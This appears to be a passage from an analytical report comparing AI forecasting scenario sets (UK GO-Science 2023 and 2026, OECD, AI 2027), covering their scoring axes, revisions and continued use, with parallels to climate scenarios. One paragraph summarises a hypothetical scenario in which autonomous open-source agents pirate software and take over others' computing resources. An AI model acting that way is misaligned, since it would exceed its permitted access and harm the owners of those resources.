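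LEAP's three scenarios can't fail in this way, because the panel must choose the one that best matches what happened, and there will always be a best match. The panel's expected vote shares can still turn out to be wrong. But checking them may take some organising, because the vote is due at the end of 2030 and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that began in 2025.

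One result outside a range is weak evidence that the people who set it judged badly. If each of the OECD's seven ranges had a 90% chance of containing the outcome, and the outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would fall outside its range about half the time. Three or more would do so only about 3% of the time, which would suggest that the ranges were too narrow. But the same models drive progress in several of these areas, so several misses could have one cause. The calculation also needs a stated probability, such as 90%, and neither the OECD nor the UK office gives one.

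A builder can avoid misses by making the range very wide. Under the OECD's rules, the 80% horizons for software in mid-2030 run from 52 minutes to more than a month, a difference of more than nine doublings. *AI 2027* gives no range for the pace of progress before its endings split, so it was almost certain to miss, but its errors were easy to find and measure. The fairest way to judge a set is by both how often outcomes fall inside its ranges and how narrow those ranges are.

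Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variance in their experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a scenario builder asked each expert for a single best guess and used the spread of the answers as the range, it would leave out the second half and be too narrow. Its standard deviation would be about 71% of the full value ($\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$). Hobbs and colleagues avoided this mistake by including both extremes, although their experts mostly expected the middle two scenarios.

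Giving values for intermediate dates would let users find errors sooner. Anyone who calculated the OECD's figure for May 2026 could see, four years before the target date, that the first doubling had been too slow. If Hobbs and colleagues had printed that figure next to the one for 2030, a department could have corrected the software numbers in its plans without waiting for a new set.

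## How scenario sets are revised and replaced

A department that waits for a new scenario set must then work out how it relates to the old one. The UK's Government Office for Science replaced its whole set in June 2026, more than two years after building the first, while the AI Futures Project revises its model every few months. Both explain their changes, but readers who only subtract the old numbers from the new ones can still reach the wrong conclusion.

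### What changed in the UK set

In Annex C of the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science pairs four of its five new scenarios with a predecessor. The fifth, "Augmented Growth", has no predecessor. The table compares scores taken from the scenario texts on the five axes that both editions share. An asterisk marks a change that the annex leaves out.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation |
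|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3* | 1 | 5 → 4* | 3 → 5 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5 | 1 → 2* | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4* | 2 → 1 |

Ten of the 20 scores changed, and the office lists six of the changes with a short reason for each. It raised access in "Slow Burn" because developers there concentrate on products and businesses can easily adapt open-weight models. It lowered adoption in the same scenario to mark the lowest level it considers plausible for 2030. "Transformation Economy" has higher adoption than its predecessor because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. In "Take-Off", the lower score for cooperation reflects the AI race, and the lower score for security reflects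 themes from a second old scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI".

One of the six changes listed in the annex doesn't match the scenario text. The annex raises access in "Slow Burn" from 1 to 2, but the text gives it a 3. The description of the accompanying chart also puts it at about 3, but this is weak confirmation because the same description puts security at about 5, where the text has 4. The office may have changed the access score late and forgotten to update the annex, but a reader can't tell which figure it intended.

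### Why a lower score can mean more capable AI

The Government Office for Science also moved the ends of the scales. The capability scale started in 2023 with systems that only answer requests, but the 2026 scale starts with a system that automates many digital tasks and struggles with longer, open-ended ones.

Suppose capability had a true level $c$, and the ends of the scale were at $L$ and $H$. The score would be

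$$s = 1 + 4\,\frac{c-L}{H-L}.$$

Suppose the old scale runs from 10 to 50 in invented units and the new one from 40 to 80. A scenario at level 30 scores 3 on the old scale. Its successor, at level 40, scores only 1 on the new scale, even though it describes more capable AI.

Something like this happened to "Open Frontier", whose capability score fell from 3 to 1. The office's stated reason is that the scenario now represents a slowdown instead of a continuation of current progress. That reason concerns the pace of progress, not the level that AI reaches. The descriptions of 2030 in the two editions show the difference:

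| | AI "Wild West", score 3 | "Open Frontier", score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Automation costs some programming jobs | AI outperforms experts and writes nearly all code |
| Everyday work | AI assistants help with administrative tasks | AI does well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant |
| Working together | Not described | Groups of AI agents plan, delegate and check each other's work |
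| Science | Environmental monitoring | Contributions to drug discovery and new materials |
| Crime | Fraud, phishing and cloned voices | Automated cyberattacks that last for weeks |

On almost every row, the scenario with the lower score has the more capable AI. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 text concentrates on generated text, sound and video, and may not mention every ability the AI has. A 3 on the old scale was also halfway to an early form of general intelligence, which suggests more autonomy than the story describes. Even so, the Government Office for Science described "Wild West" as having "moderate improvements" in AI, which is hard to read as a level above systems that outperform expert programmers.

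The top of the scale is harder to compare. In the 2023 scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which scores 5, AI can work on one task for several days or weeks. In "Augmented Growth", which scores 3, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. But the first figure measures the AI's working time and the second measures a person's. An AI that works for a week might finish a job that would take a person a year. The 2023 system can also do almost any task without special training, whereas the AI in "Augmented Growth" matches the average person at most cognitive tasks.

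The office could have linked the two scales by scoring the same systems on both. Scoring one system this way would show roughly how far the scale had moved. With two, such as the best systems of 2023 and 2026, readers could also tell whether the steps had become larger or smaller, provided the steps within each scale are about equal.

### Scores that stayed the same

A score can also stay the same when the scenario changes. "AI Disappoints" and "Slow Burn" both score 1 for capability, but in the first, the big laboratories are only just moving beyond advanced generative AI in 2030, while in the second, AI writes nearly all code.

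"Wild West" and "Open Frontier" both score 5 for access, but the scores mean different things because the office moved constraints on compute and data from the access axis to the capability axis. On the old axis, a 5 implied an unconstrained supply of chips. "Open Frontier" has open models but scarce compute. A department that used "Wild West" to plan for cheap, abundant compute can't simply substitute "Open Frontier".

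The definition of high adoption also changed. In 2023, the top of that axis included a public that felt positive about AI. The 2026 definition covers how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it, but not whether they like it, so "Transformation Economy" can score 5 despite large protests against AI. Those protests would have counted against a 5 under the old definition, so the new definition may partly explain the rise from 3 to 5, along with the reason the office gives.

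Moving misuse to a different axis may also explain a score that the annex leaves out. The 2023 edition counted the level of AI misuse under use, although its stories also discussed misuse under safety. The 2026 edition counts malicious use under security, but the office does not list this change among its adjustments to the axes. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored 5 for safety because its systems did what their operators expected. Systems in "Transformation Economy" generally do so too, but serious misuse persists, and the scenario scores 4.

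The new set made it easier for a scenario to score highly on cooperation. The old maximum required countries to share resources and align their rules, with less conflict around the world. The new maximum allows strategic competition and the militarisation of AI to continue, as long as nations agree on shared standards. "Augmented Growth" scores 5 even though some countries only partly comply with the standards and suspicion of cheating is growing. No scenario in the first set scored above 3, but because the scale changed, the higher score does not by itself show that the office has become optimistic about diplomacy.

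### What the merger removed

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" overlapped with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", so the office merged it into "Take-Off". Both old scenarios had a capability score of 5 and little international cooperation, but otherwise they differed widely. One scored 5 for access and 1 for safety, while the other scored 1 for access and 4 for safety.

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents, which pirate software and take over other people's computing resources to reach their goals. Anyone can use these agents, and the large companies are a few weeks behind. In "Take-Off", notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. The new set therefore has no scenario in which the most capable AI in the world is also free to download.

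"Open Frontier" includes some of the lost material, such as rogue systems and widespread misuse of open models. A department that used "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to test a law on open models should probably move to "Open Frontier", although the annex points to "Take-Off". The department should also keep the old scenario as an extreme case, because AI in "Open Frontier" is still weak at open-ended work.

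The merger also changed the problem in "Knife's Edge", in which a company releases an AI that passes the agreed safety checks, but people don't know whether it is safe because nobody can evaluate it in every use. That story tests how officials would act under this uncertainty. Readers of "Take-Off" know that the leading system is dangerous, and the story instead tests what happens when officials wrongly dismiss the danger. A team can recover part of the old problem from the office's exercise on shocks, which includes a failure of agreed safety checks.

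"Transformation Economy" has a different kind of AI from its predecessor, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", though the annex mentions only the change in adoption. In the older scenario, companies build narrow systems for particular jobs, and automation is concentrated in fields such as IT, accounting, taxis and freight. In the 2026 scenario, general systems do most remote work, while jobs with a large physical component are comparatively stable. A transport department that used the old scenario to examine driverless freight would find much less about it in the new one.

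The office deliberately left largely favourable futures out of its 2023 set. It added "Augmented Growth", which describes an economic boom, in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The addition reflects a change in what the office wanted from the set, so it is not evidence that a boom has become more likely.

### Revising a model every few months

A model avoids some of these problems because its outputs have units. The AI Futures Project publishes dates for milestones, so readers can see when a median moves by a year, although it is harder to see why it moved.

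The combined simulation of December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had. The project attributed most of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which was mainly a change in the model rather than the result of a sudden slowdown in AI. In April 2026 the project moved its dates earlier, partly because measured time horizons were growing faster than it had assumed. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved them slightly earlier again.

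The milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. A company might prefer an automated coder to its human engineers even if its best programmer was still better than the AI at some tasks, so part of any difference between the two dates can come from the change in definition.

The measurements can also change without any new AI system. For example, METR's move to a larger task suite cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days. If a milestone is ten doublings away, that revision alone makes its projected date about 11 months earlier. The new estimate is better evidence if the larger suite is the better measure, but the revision doesn't mean that AI progress sped up between the two estimates.

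A builder can separate such causes by changing one input at a time. The example below doesn't use the project's model. It starts with the OECD's figures for software (a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% reliability in August 2025 and a doubling time of 7 months) and estimates when the horizon will reach one working month. It then adds a newer measurement, a shorter doubling time and a milestone of one working week, which is a change of definition invented for this example.

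| Change, added to those above it | Date of milestone | Moved earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| None | August 2030 | |
| New measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | September 2029 | 11 months |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | Early 2028 | 20 months |
| Milestone of 40 hours instead of 167 | June 2027 | 7 months |

The date moves by just over three years, and only seven months of that comes from the new definition. This split depends on the order in which the changes are made. If the definition had changed first, while the doubling time was still 7 months, the easier milestone would have brought the date forward by 14 months, because it removes about two doublings. A builder should therefore state the order in which it made the changes, or publish the result for each order.

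Readers of the AI Futures Project can nearly do this themselves with its adjustable model. But the forecasters also use their judgement, which no one can rerun with last year's data. The most useful record would give the model's result and the forecasters' adjustment separately.

Frequent revision also makes planning harder for users. A ministry can't rewrite a five-year plan every time a median moves by a few months. It could decide in advance how large a change would matter, such as one that moves a milestone from after the end of a programme to before it. It could then keep using the model without responding to smaller revisions.

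### What a good replacement records

Users who want to trace an old conclusion to a new scenario set need the old edition, a table that matches its parts to the new ones, a reason for each change, and a statement of which earlier conclusions still hold. That statement is the most valuable, because most users want to know whether they must repeat their work.

| Record | Government Office for Science | AI Futures Project |
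|---|---|---|
| Old version available | Yes, but with confusing dates | Yes |
| Correspondence table | Partly: four score changes missing, one wrong | Partly: it compares its old and new models, but the milestones differ |
| Reasons for changes | Partly: six scores explained, but not what the new scale ends do to them | Mostly: its updates explain why dates moved |
| Conclusions that still hold | No | Partly: it graded its predictions for 2025 |

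The reference list in the Government Office for Science's 2026 edition links to the old edition, so readers can check the changes. But the 2026 edition gives three different dates for the old one: April 2024 on the contents page, April 2025 in the heading of the annex, and January 2024 in a column of the table. The old cover is dated January 2024, and the office published that edition in April 2025.

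The AI Futures Project keeps *AI 2027* and its research supplements online. In January 2026, it also published a clarification after news articles misreported how its forecasts had changed. Its grading of the 2025 predictions shows which parts of the story ran late, but not whether the lessons about oversight or the race between countries still apply at a slower pace.

The office could have made a similar check, since each 2023 scenario listed key turning points for 2025. In "Wild West", authoritarian states begin to sell capable AI services around the world at competitive prices. The 2026 edition reports that DeepSeek's system of January 2025 was cheap to train and that China has since led in open-weight models. This matches the scenario fairly well, but the office doesn't point it out. It could also have checked the turning points that match less well, such as a conflict in 2025 that cuts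 the supply of advanced chips.

It could have compared its findings as well. The two editions have separate lists, which together show what became of five earlier conclusions:

| 2023 finding | In the 2026 findings |
|---|---|
| More general systems will be harder to evaluate | Repeated |
| A few companies will dominate for some years, with more potential for change later | The market will remain highly concentrated towards 2030 |
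| Narrow systems could cause problems through widespread automation | Replaced by a finding about cognitive work in general |
| Laws on open models may need to cover anyone who adapts or uses them | No equivalent |
| Reducing bias and improving AI skills would help in any future | No equivalent |

The office may have dropped the finding about open models because it dropped the scenario it came from, or only because the new list is shorter, so the finding's absence doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong. A department that changed its policy because of the finding needs to know why it was dropped.

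Until builders supply such a statement, users can make a rough one by listing the features of the old scenario that each conclusion depended on. Suppose a department used "Wild West" to test its defences against voice-cloning fraud. The result depends on cheap cloning and many criminals. More capable AI makes neither less likely, so the department can keep the result and look for new threats. If it had instead concluded that human programmers would have time to check AI-written code, it would need to repeat the test, because AI writes nearly all code in "Open Frontier".

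## Why older sets stay in use

A department that checks its old conclusions against a new scenario set may find good reasons to keep some of them. Many people keep using an old set without making that check, and their reasons matter because each calls for a different remedy. A set's age alone isn't the problem, since it may have no successor. The UK Government Office for Science had no newer set until June 2026, so it is unsurprising that its 2023 scenarios were popular until then.

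| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it at work |
|---|---|
| Publication delay | Users treat the publication date as the date of the evidence |
| Work already built on the old set | Users keep it for existing projects but choose the new set for new ones |
| Comparison with earlier studies | Users run old and new scenarios side by side, or name the results they want to match |
| Official standing | Users follow a government or assessment body even when newer evidence exists elsewhere |
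| Ease of citation | A figure spreads without its date, range or conditions |
| Usefulness as an extreme case | Users pick only the outermost scenario and call it extreme |
| No notice of withdrawal | Use falls soon after a notice appears |

A count of publications can't separate these causes, and it makes neglect look more common than it is, because a project that began before the replacement may finish long after it. Suppose every new project switches to the new set at once. If projects last $\tau$ years on average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), the share of newly finished work that still uses the old set after $t$ years is

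$$e^{-t/\tau}.$$

For academic projects that take two years on average, the share still using the older set is 61% after one year and 22% after three. For policy projects that take six months, it is 37% after six months and 14% after a year. Only use above these levels needs an explanation beyond slow projects.

### The UK's 2023 set

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) did its research and interviews for the first set between April and September 2023, according to its companion paper on risks (GO-Science, 2023). It published the scenarios on 28 April 2025, after 19 of the 87 months (22%) between the end of the research and the end of 2030 had passed. The OECD's delay, from October 2025 to February 2026, used up about 5%. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI time horizons grew about 20-fold during the UK delay. In April 2025, GO-Science was still describing Google's chatbot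 Bard as a current product, more than a year after Google had renamed it.

The late release also makes the AI 2030 Scenarios set look newer than it is. Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* (2025), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, dates the set to 28 April 2025, and the office cites it as a 2025 work. A list of scenario sets sorted by publication date would place it after *AI 2027*, which came out earlier that month but drew on much newer evidence.

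In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that departments had used the old scenarios widely and that the scenarios were still in "regular demand". Their official standing may explain some of this demand, because officials could have used the OECD's newer scenarios from February onwards. But the office gives no figures, and the same officials may have used both sets.

Nobody seems to have published a new analysis based on the 2023 set since it was replaced. That is weak evidence that departments have stopped using it, because they rarely publish their stress tests. The users who can be traced switched quickly. The Department of Health and Social Care switched before the new set was public. Its case study in the 2026 edition uses "Augmented Growth", which has no counterpart in the old set. The department had taken part in the workshops, so it knew about the new scenarios earlier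 than most.

Outside government, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) had used the new set by August to check a library of crisis scenarios. In a first assessment, each crisis fitted at least two of the five futures. The paper also argues that scenarios about advanced AI mostly go unused because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. If so, the failure to use any scenario set may be a bigger problem than the continued use of old ones.

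Turning scenarios into such statements would also make the scenarios harder to replace. The US, for example, derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios. Anyone who changed those scenarios would have had to check the list again.

### Whether readers learn of the replacement

The old set is an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The new edition has its own page, where the Government Office for Science describes it as an updated version of the 2025 report. That tells readers of the new set that an older one exists, but readers who start from the old set need a note pointing them to the new one. The January 2026 version of the old page predates the new edition, so it doesn't show whether DSIT has since added such a note.

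The UK government's website has a standard banner for withdrawn publications, but it would not suit this page well, because the page also holds the discussion paper and its other annex, on risks, which the office has not replaced. A note next to the scenarios linking to the 2026 edition would be enough.

The office can't correct summaries of its scenarios on other people's pages. Zac Bourne and Hidayah Ismail summarised the old set for the law firm Burges Salmon's readers in *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*. Their summary includes the office's warning that the scenarios might become dated, but in July 2026 it still didn't mention the replacement. A client who found it through a search engine wouldn't learn from it that a newer set existed. This shows how a new user could come to the old scenarios, but it isn't evidence that anyone still applies them.

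People sometimes choose an older set even when they know about a newer one. For Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026), the organisers planned a July 2026 workshop in Washington around a slow and a fast scenario for 2030, both based partly on the OECD's February set. Danny Buerkli of the Windfall Trust, the co-organiser, had advised on the newer UK scenarios, so the organisers probably knew about them and preferred the OECD's for this purpose. The OECD scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress, which suits a slow–fast comparison, and they don't focus on Britain.

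Bengio and colleagues also built the OECD's four scenarios into a major assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so anyone who relies on that report also relies on the OECD's evidence from 2025. This will be true until a new edition appears, however much AI advances in the meantime.

### An old doubling time in a new set

A new set can reuse old inputs. In its 2026 evidence annex, the Government Office for Science still uses the seven-month doubling time for AI time horizons that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025. However, the METR figures in the introduction (4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026) imply a doubling time of about three months.

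The earlier date may be wrong. According to *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that lists results from METR's first task suite, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had one of 6.4 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger suite, lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A 35% cut would lower GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, so the office may have used GPT-4's value and dated it a year late. But a similar cut would lower Claude 3 Opus's horizon to about 4 minutes, and the date would be right.

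The seven-month figure is too slow for this period in either case:

| Start | End, February 2026 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes, March 2024 | 12 hours | 7.5 | 3.1 months |
| 4 minutes, March 2023 | 12 hours | 7.5 | 4.7 months |
| 4 minutes, March 2023 | 5 hours | 6.2 | 5.6 months |

The last row combines the earlier date with the lower bound of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower bound allows for the finding in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that most reasonable changes to the method lower recent 50% horizons but generally keep them inside the published intervals. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from March 2023, it would have been only about two hours in February 2026, a level GPT-5 had passed in August 2025.

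The seven-month doubling time is more accurate for earlier years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). The post also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, so seven months could become a reasonable figure again. The office mistakenly used a long-run average as the current rate.

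The most likely reason the office used the older figure is that it is easy to cite, because "every seven months" is memorable and comes from a well-known study. The office may also have chosen the figure deliberately, since the office applies it to "many domains", not only to software. The office's drafts would show whether staff had compared the figure with the newer measurements.

If the doubling time is 4.7 months instead of seven, AI would reach month-long tasks in summer 2027 instead of spring 2028, and a department preparing for the later date could lose most of a year of preparation time.

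Other old figures in the same annex probably do less harm than a three-year-old time horizon, which is wrong by a factor of more than 100. For example, the office takes Taiwan's share of advanced chip production from a 2023 article in *The Economist*. Chip factories take years to build, so a three-year-old share is likely to be roughly right.

### Why climate researchers kept using RCP8.5

Climate researchers have replaced their scenarios several times, which gives a longer record of how old sets stay in use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published the SRES emissions scenarios in 2000. Researchers added greenhouse-gas paths called RCPs in 2011 and five accounts of how society might develop, called SSPs, in 2017. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the scenarios for the next round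 of climate modelling.

Each change took years. The Scenario Evolution Process, a research initiative that is reviewing the SSPs, describes the social and economic data in SRES as increasingly outdated by the late 2000s. The initiative's review runs until 2030, and its members have not yet decided whether the SSPs need a small update or a new design. Meanwhile, the SSPs remain the standard for much official work, including tools for the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors.

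Much of the delay arises because climate models take a lot of resources to run. Modelling groups simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land under each scenario, and they have the resources to run only a few. Impact researchers then convert the results to a local scale and correct known biases before they can study floods or harvests. In the previous round, the step from emissions data to final model runs took from 2015 to 2020. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that five of the projected years had already passed by the end.

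The IPCC's 2022 assessment made limited use of the new model runs because few researchers had yet published impact studies based on them. The older scenarios stayed in use because existing work relied on them, and telling people about the new ones would have made little difference.

RCP8.5, the highest of the main greenhouse-gas paths, is the best-known older scenario still in use. It is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this path generally requires a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that researchers shouldn't present it as business as usual. Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge emissions that high implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends.

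Researchers used it heavily all the same. By about 2020, RCP8.5 was the most common climate path in studies that paired RCPs with SSPs, at 29%. Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie counted thousands of papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used it. They blamed several features of how climate research works:

1. Some users wanted to explore extreme outcomes and others wanted guidance for policy, and both groups took the same scenario for their purpose.
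2. The IPCC, which assesses research, had also come to influence which scenarios researchers used.
3. Researchers had chosen the RCPs before the matching accounts of society were ready, and this temporary arrangement lasted for years.
4. Authors and reviewers rarely asked whether a scenario was still plausible.
5. The scenarios were so technical that many users couldn't easily judge them.

The third and fourth points explain how an extreme path could become a default. RCP8.5 came without an account of society, so readers had no obvious story about coal to question. But a count of papers can't show how many researchers misused it, because a study that tests a sea wall against very high warming counts the same as one that presents the result as the expected future. To tell them apart, someone would have to read a sample of the papers and record what each says about the scenario's likelihood.

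### The case for keeping a high scenario

Defenders of RCP8.5 argue that engineers need to know what would make a dam or sea wall fail, even if those conditions are unlikely. They add that the climate could respond more strongly than expected, so moderate emissions might still bring very high warming. They also argue that a strong signal is easier to distinguish from natural variation, and that researchers who use RCP8.5 can compare their results directly with those of many earlier studies.

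In 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 to within 1%. They argued that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century under existing and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the RCP8.5 path.

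Most of these arguments support using a high scenario, but only the one about comparison requires RCP8.5 itself. Van Vuuren and colleagues kept a high scenario for studying severe risks but set its emissions at the highest plausible level, which is lower than in the old one. Modelling groups planned to start the first runs in spring 2026. Until impact researchers have the results, a clearly labelled old high-end run is often the best option. After that, the need for an extreme case will be a weaker reason to choose RCP8.5.

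### Corrected figures for data-centre energy

People can keep repeating a wrong number even when replacing it takes no expensive modelling. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used about 8% of US electricity, and that computers and the internet might use half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Journalists, investors and politicians kept using it, although the correction was public and a better figure was just as easy to quote.

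Something similar happened with projections for data centres. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that the world's data centres would use nearly 3,000 TWh in 2030, with much lower and higher cases around that figure. The International Energy Agency's 2025 projection for the same year was 945 TWh. In *Science* in 2020, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues explained why simple extrapolations had gone wrong. From 2010 to 2018 the amount of computing in data centres grew by 550%, but their electricity use grew by only 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of computing had therefore fallen by about 20% a year:

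$$\left(\frac{1.06}{6.5}\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.80.$$

In a 2022 review, David Mytton and Masaō Ashtine traced the sources behind data-centre energy estimates. About a tenth of the sources had broken web links, and another tenth were cited with too little detail to find. This is evidence that writers cite sources without checking them, because a writer who can't open the original can only repeat what someone else wrote about it.

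Corrections also go out of date. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about twice Masanet and colleagues' figure for 2018. The two estimates use different methods, but the change is too large to ignore. Someone who still cites the 6% growth as proof that efficiency will cancel out rising demand is making the mistake that Masanet and colleagues corrected, but in the opposite direction.

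### What carries over to AI

Older climate scenarios stay in use partly because new model runs are expensive, but that reason mostly doesn't apply to AI scenarios. Anyone can recalculate the OECD's curves in minutes with a new starting horizon or doubling time. A full set takes longer because it requires experts and workshops, but the UK office replaced all five of its scenarios with far less computing than a climate projection needs. Replacing a set is expensive for users mainly because they have to redo their own work. The Department of Health and Social Care, for instance, would have to repeat some of its interviews if the next set described a different future.

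AI sets also go out of date much sooner. The five-year delay in climate modelling used up about 6% of the period to 2100, whereas the 19-month delay to the UK set used up 22% of its period. A ministry that waits a year for better AI scenarios loses nearly a quarter of the time left to 2030.

Comparison with earlier studies is a weaker reason for keeping an old AI scenario set, because few published studies use any one set. That may change as more groups build on the OECD's set. Builders can keep old and new sets comparable by scoring their old scenarios on the new scale, much as METR remeasured earlier models on its larger task suite.

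The argument about extreme cases applies mainly to the fast end of an AI set. Cheaper renewable energy made the highest emissions in climate scenarios less plausible, whereas progress in AI has overtaken the slowest scenarios. By 2026, for example, developers had already passed the level of AI that the UK's first set describes for 2030 in its "AI Disappoints" scenario. That scenario no longer works as a cautious lower limit on capability, although its account of slow adoption could still be useful. Similarly, Van Vuuren and colleagues found that many of the older low-emission paths in climate research no longer fit the trend since 2020.

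Official standing, ease of citation and the lack of replacement notices keep older sets in use for AI in almost the same way. These factors don't depend on the cost of a model, and they do more damage when the subject changes quickly. In either field, people could keep using a number out of habit for five years. For AI, that is longer than the time between the second UK set's publication and its target year.

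### Justified use and neglect

Anyone with good reasons to keep using an old set should be able to explain why the newer one doesn't suit their purpose and which conclusions depend on the outdated parts. For example, a department that keeps "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to test a law on open models can say what that scenario covers that the new set doesn't. Using the same scenario because it was already in the slides, or presenting it as the office's current view, would be neglect.

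Whether it makes sense to keep an older set also depends on how far along the work is. A team three weeks from finishing a stress test in June 2026 could reasonably have completed it with the old scenarios and added a note on the main differences. That reason doesn't apply to a team starting now. If it needs to compare its results with earlier work, it can run both sets and report the results separately.

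Users can also make their work last longer by tying conclusions to a level of capability instead of a year. Climate researchers often report impacts at 2°C or 3°C of warming, so their results stay useful even if the projected date of reaching that temperature changes. An AI study could likewise examine what happens to a benefits system once AI can do most remote work. If a new scenario set moves that point from 2030 to 2028, the team only has to revise its timetable. This works less well when the date affects the result, for instance because workers have two fewer years to retrain.

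Builders can make a set's age easier to see. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an outlook covering the next 36 months, displays a version number and the dates of the last update and last expert review, both 6 August 2026. But when a page changes over time, a reader who follows an old citation may find different projections from the ones the citing author used. Authors who cite such an outlook therefore need to give the version number, and the institute needs to keep earlier versions online.
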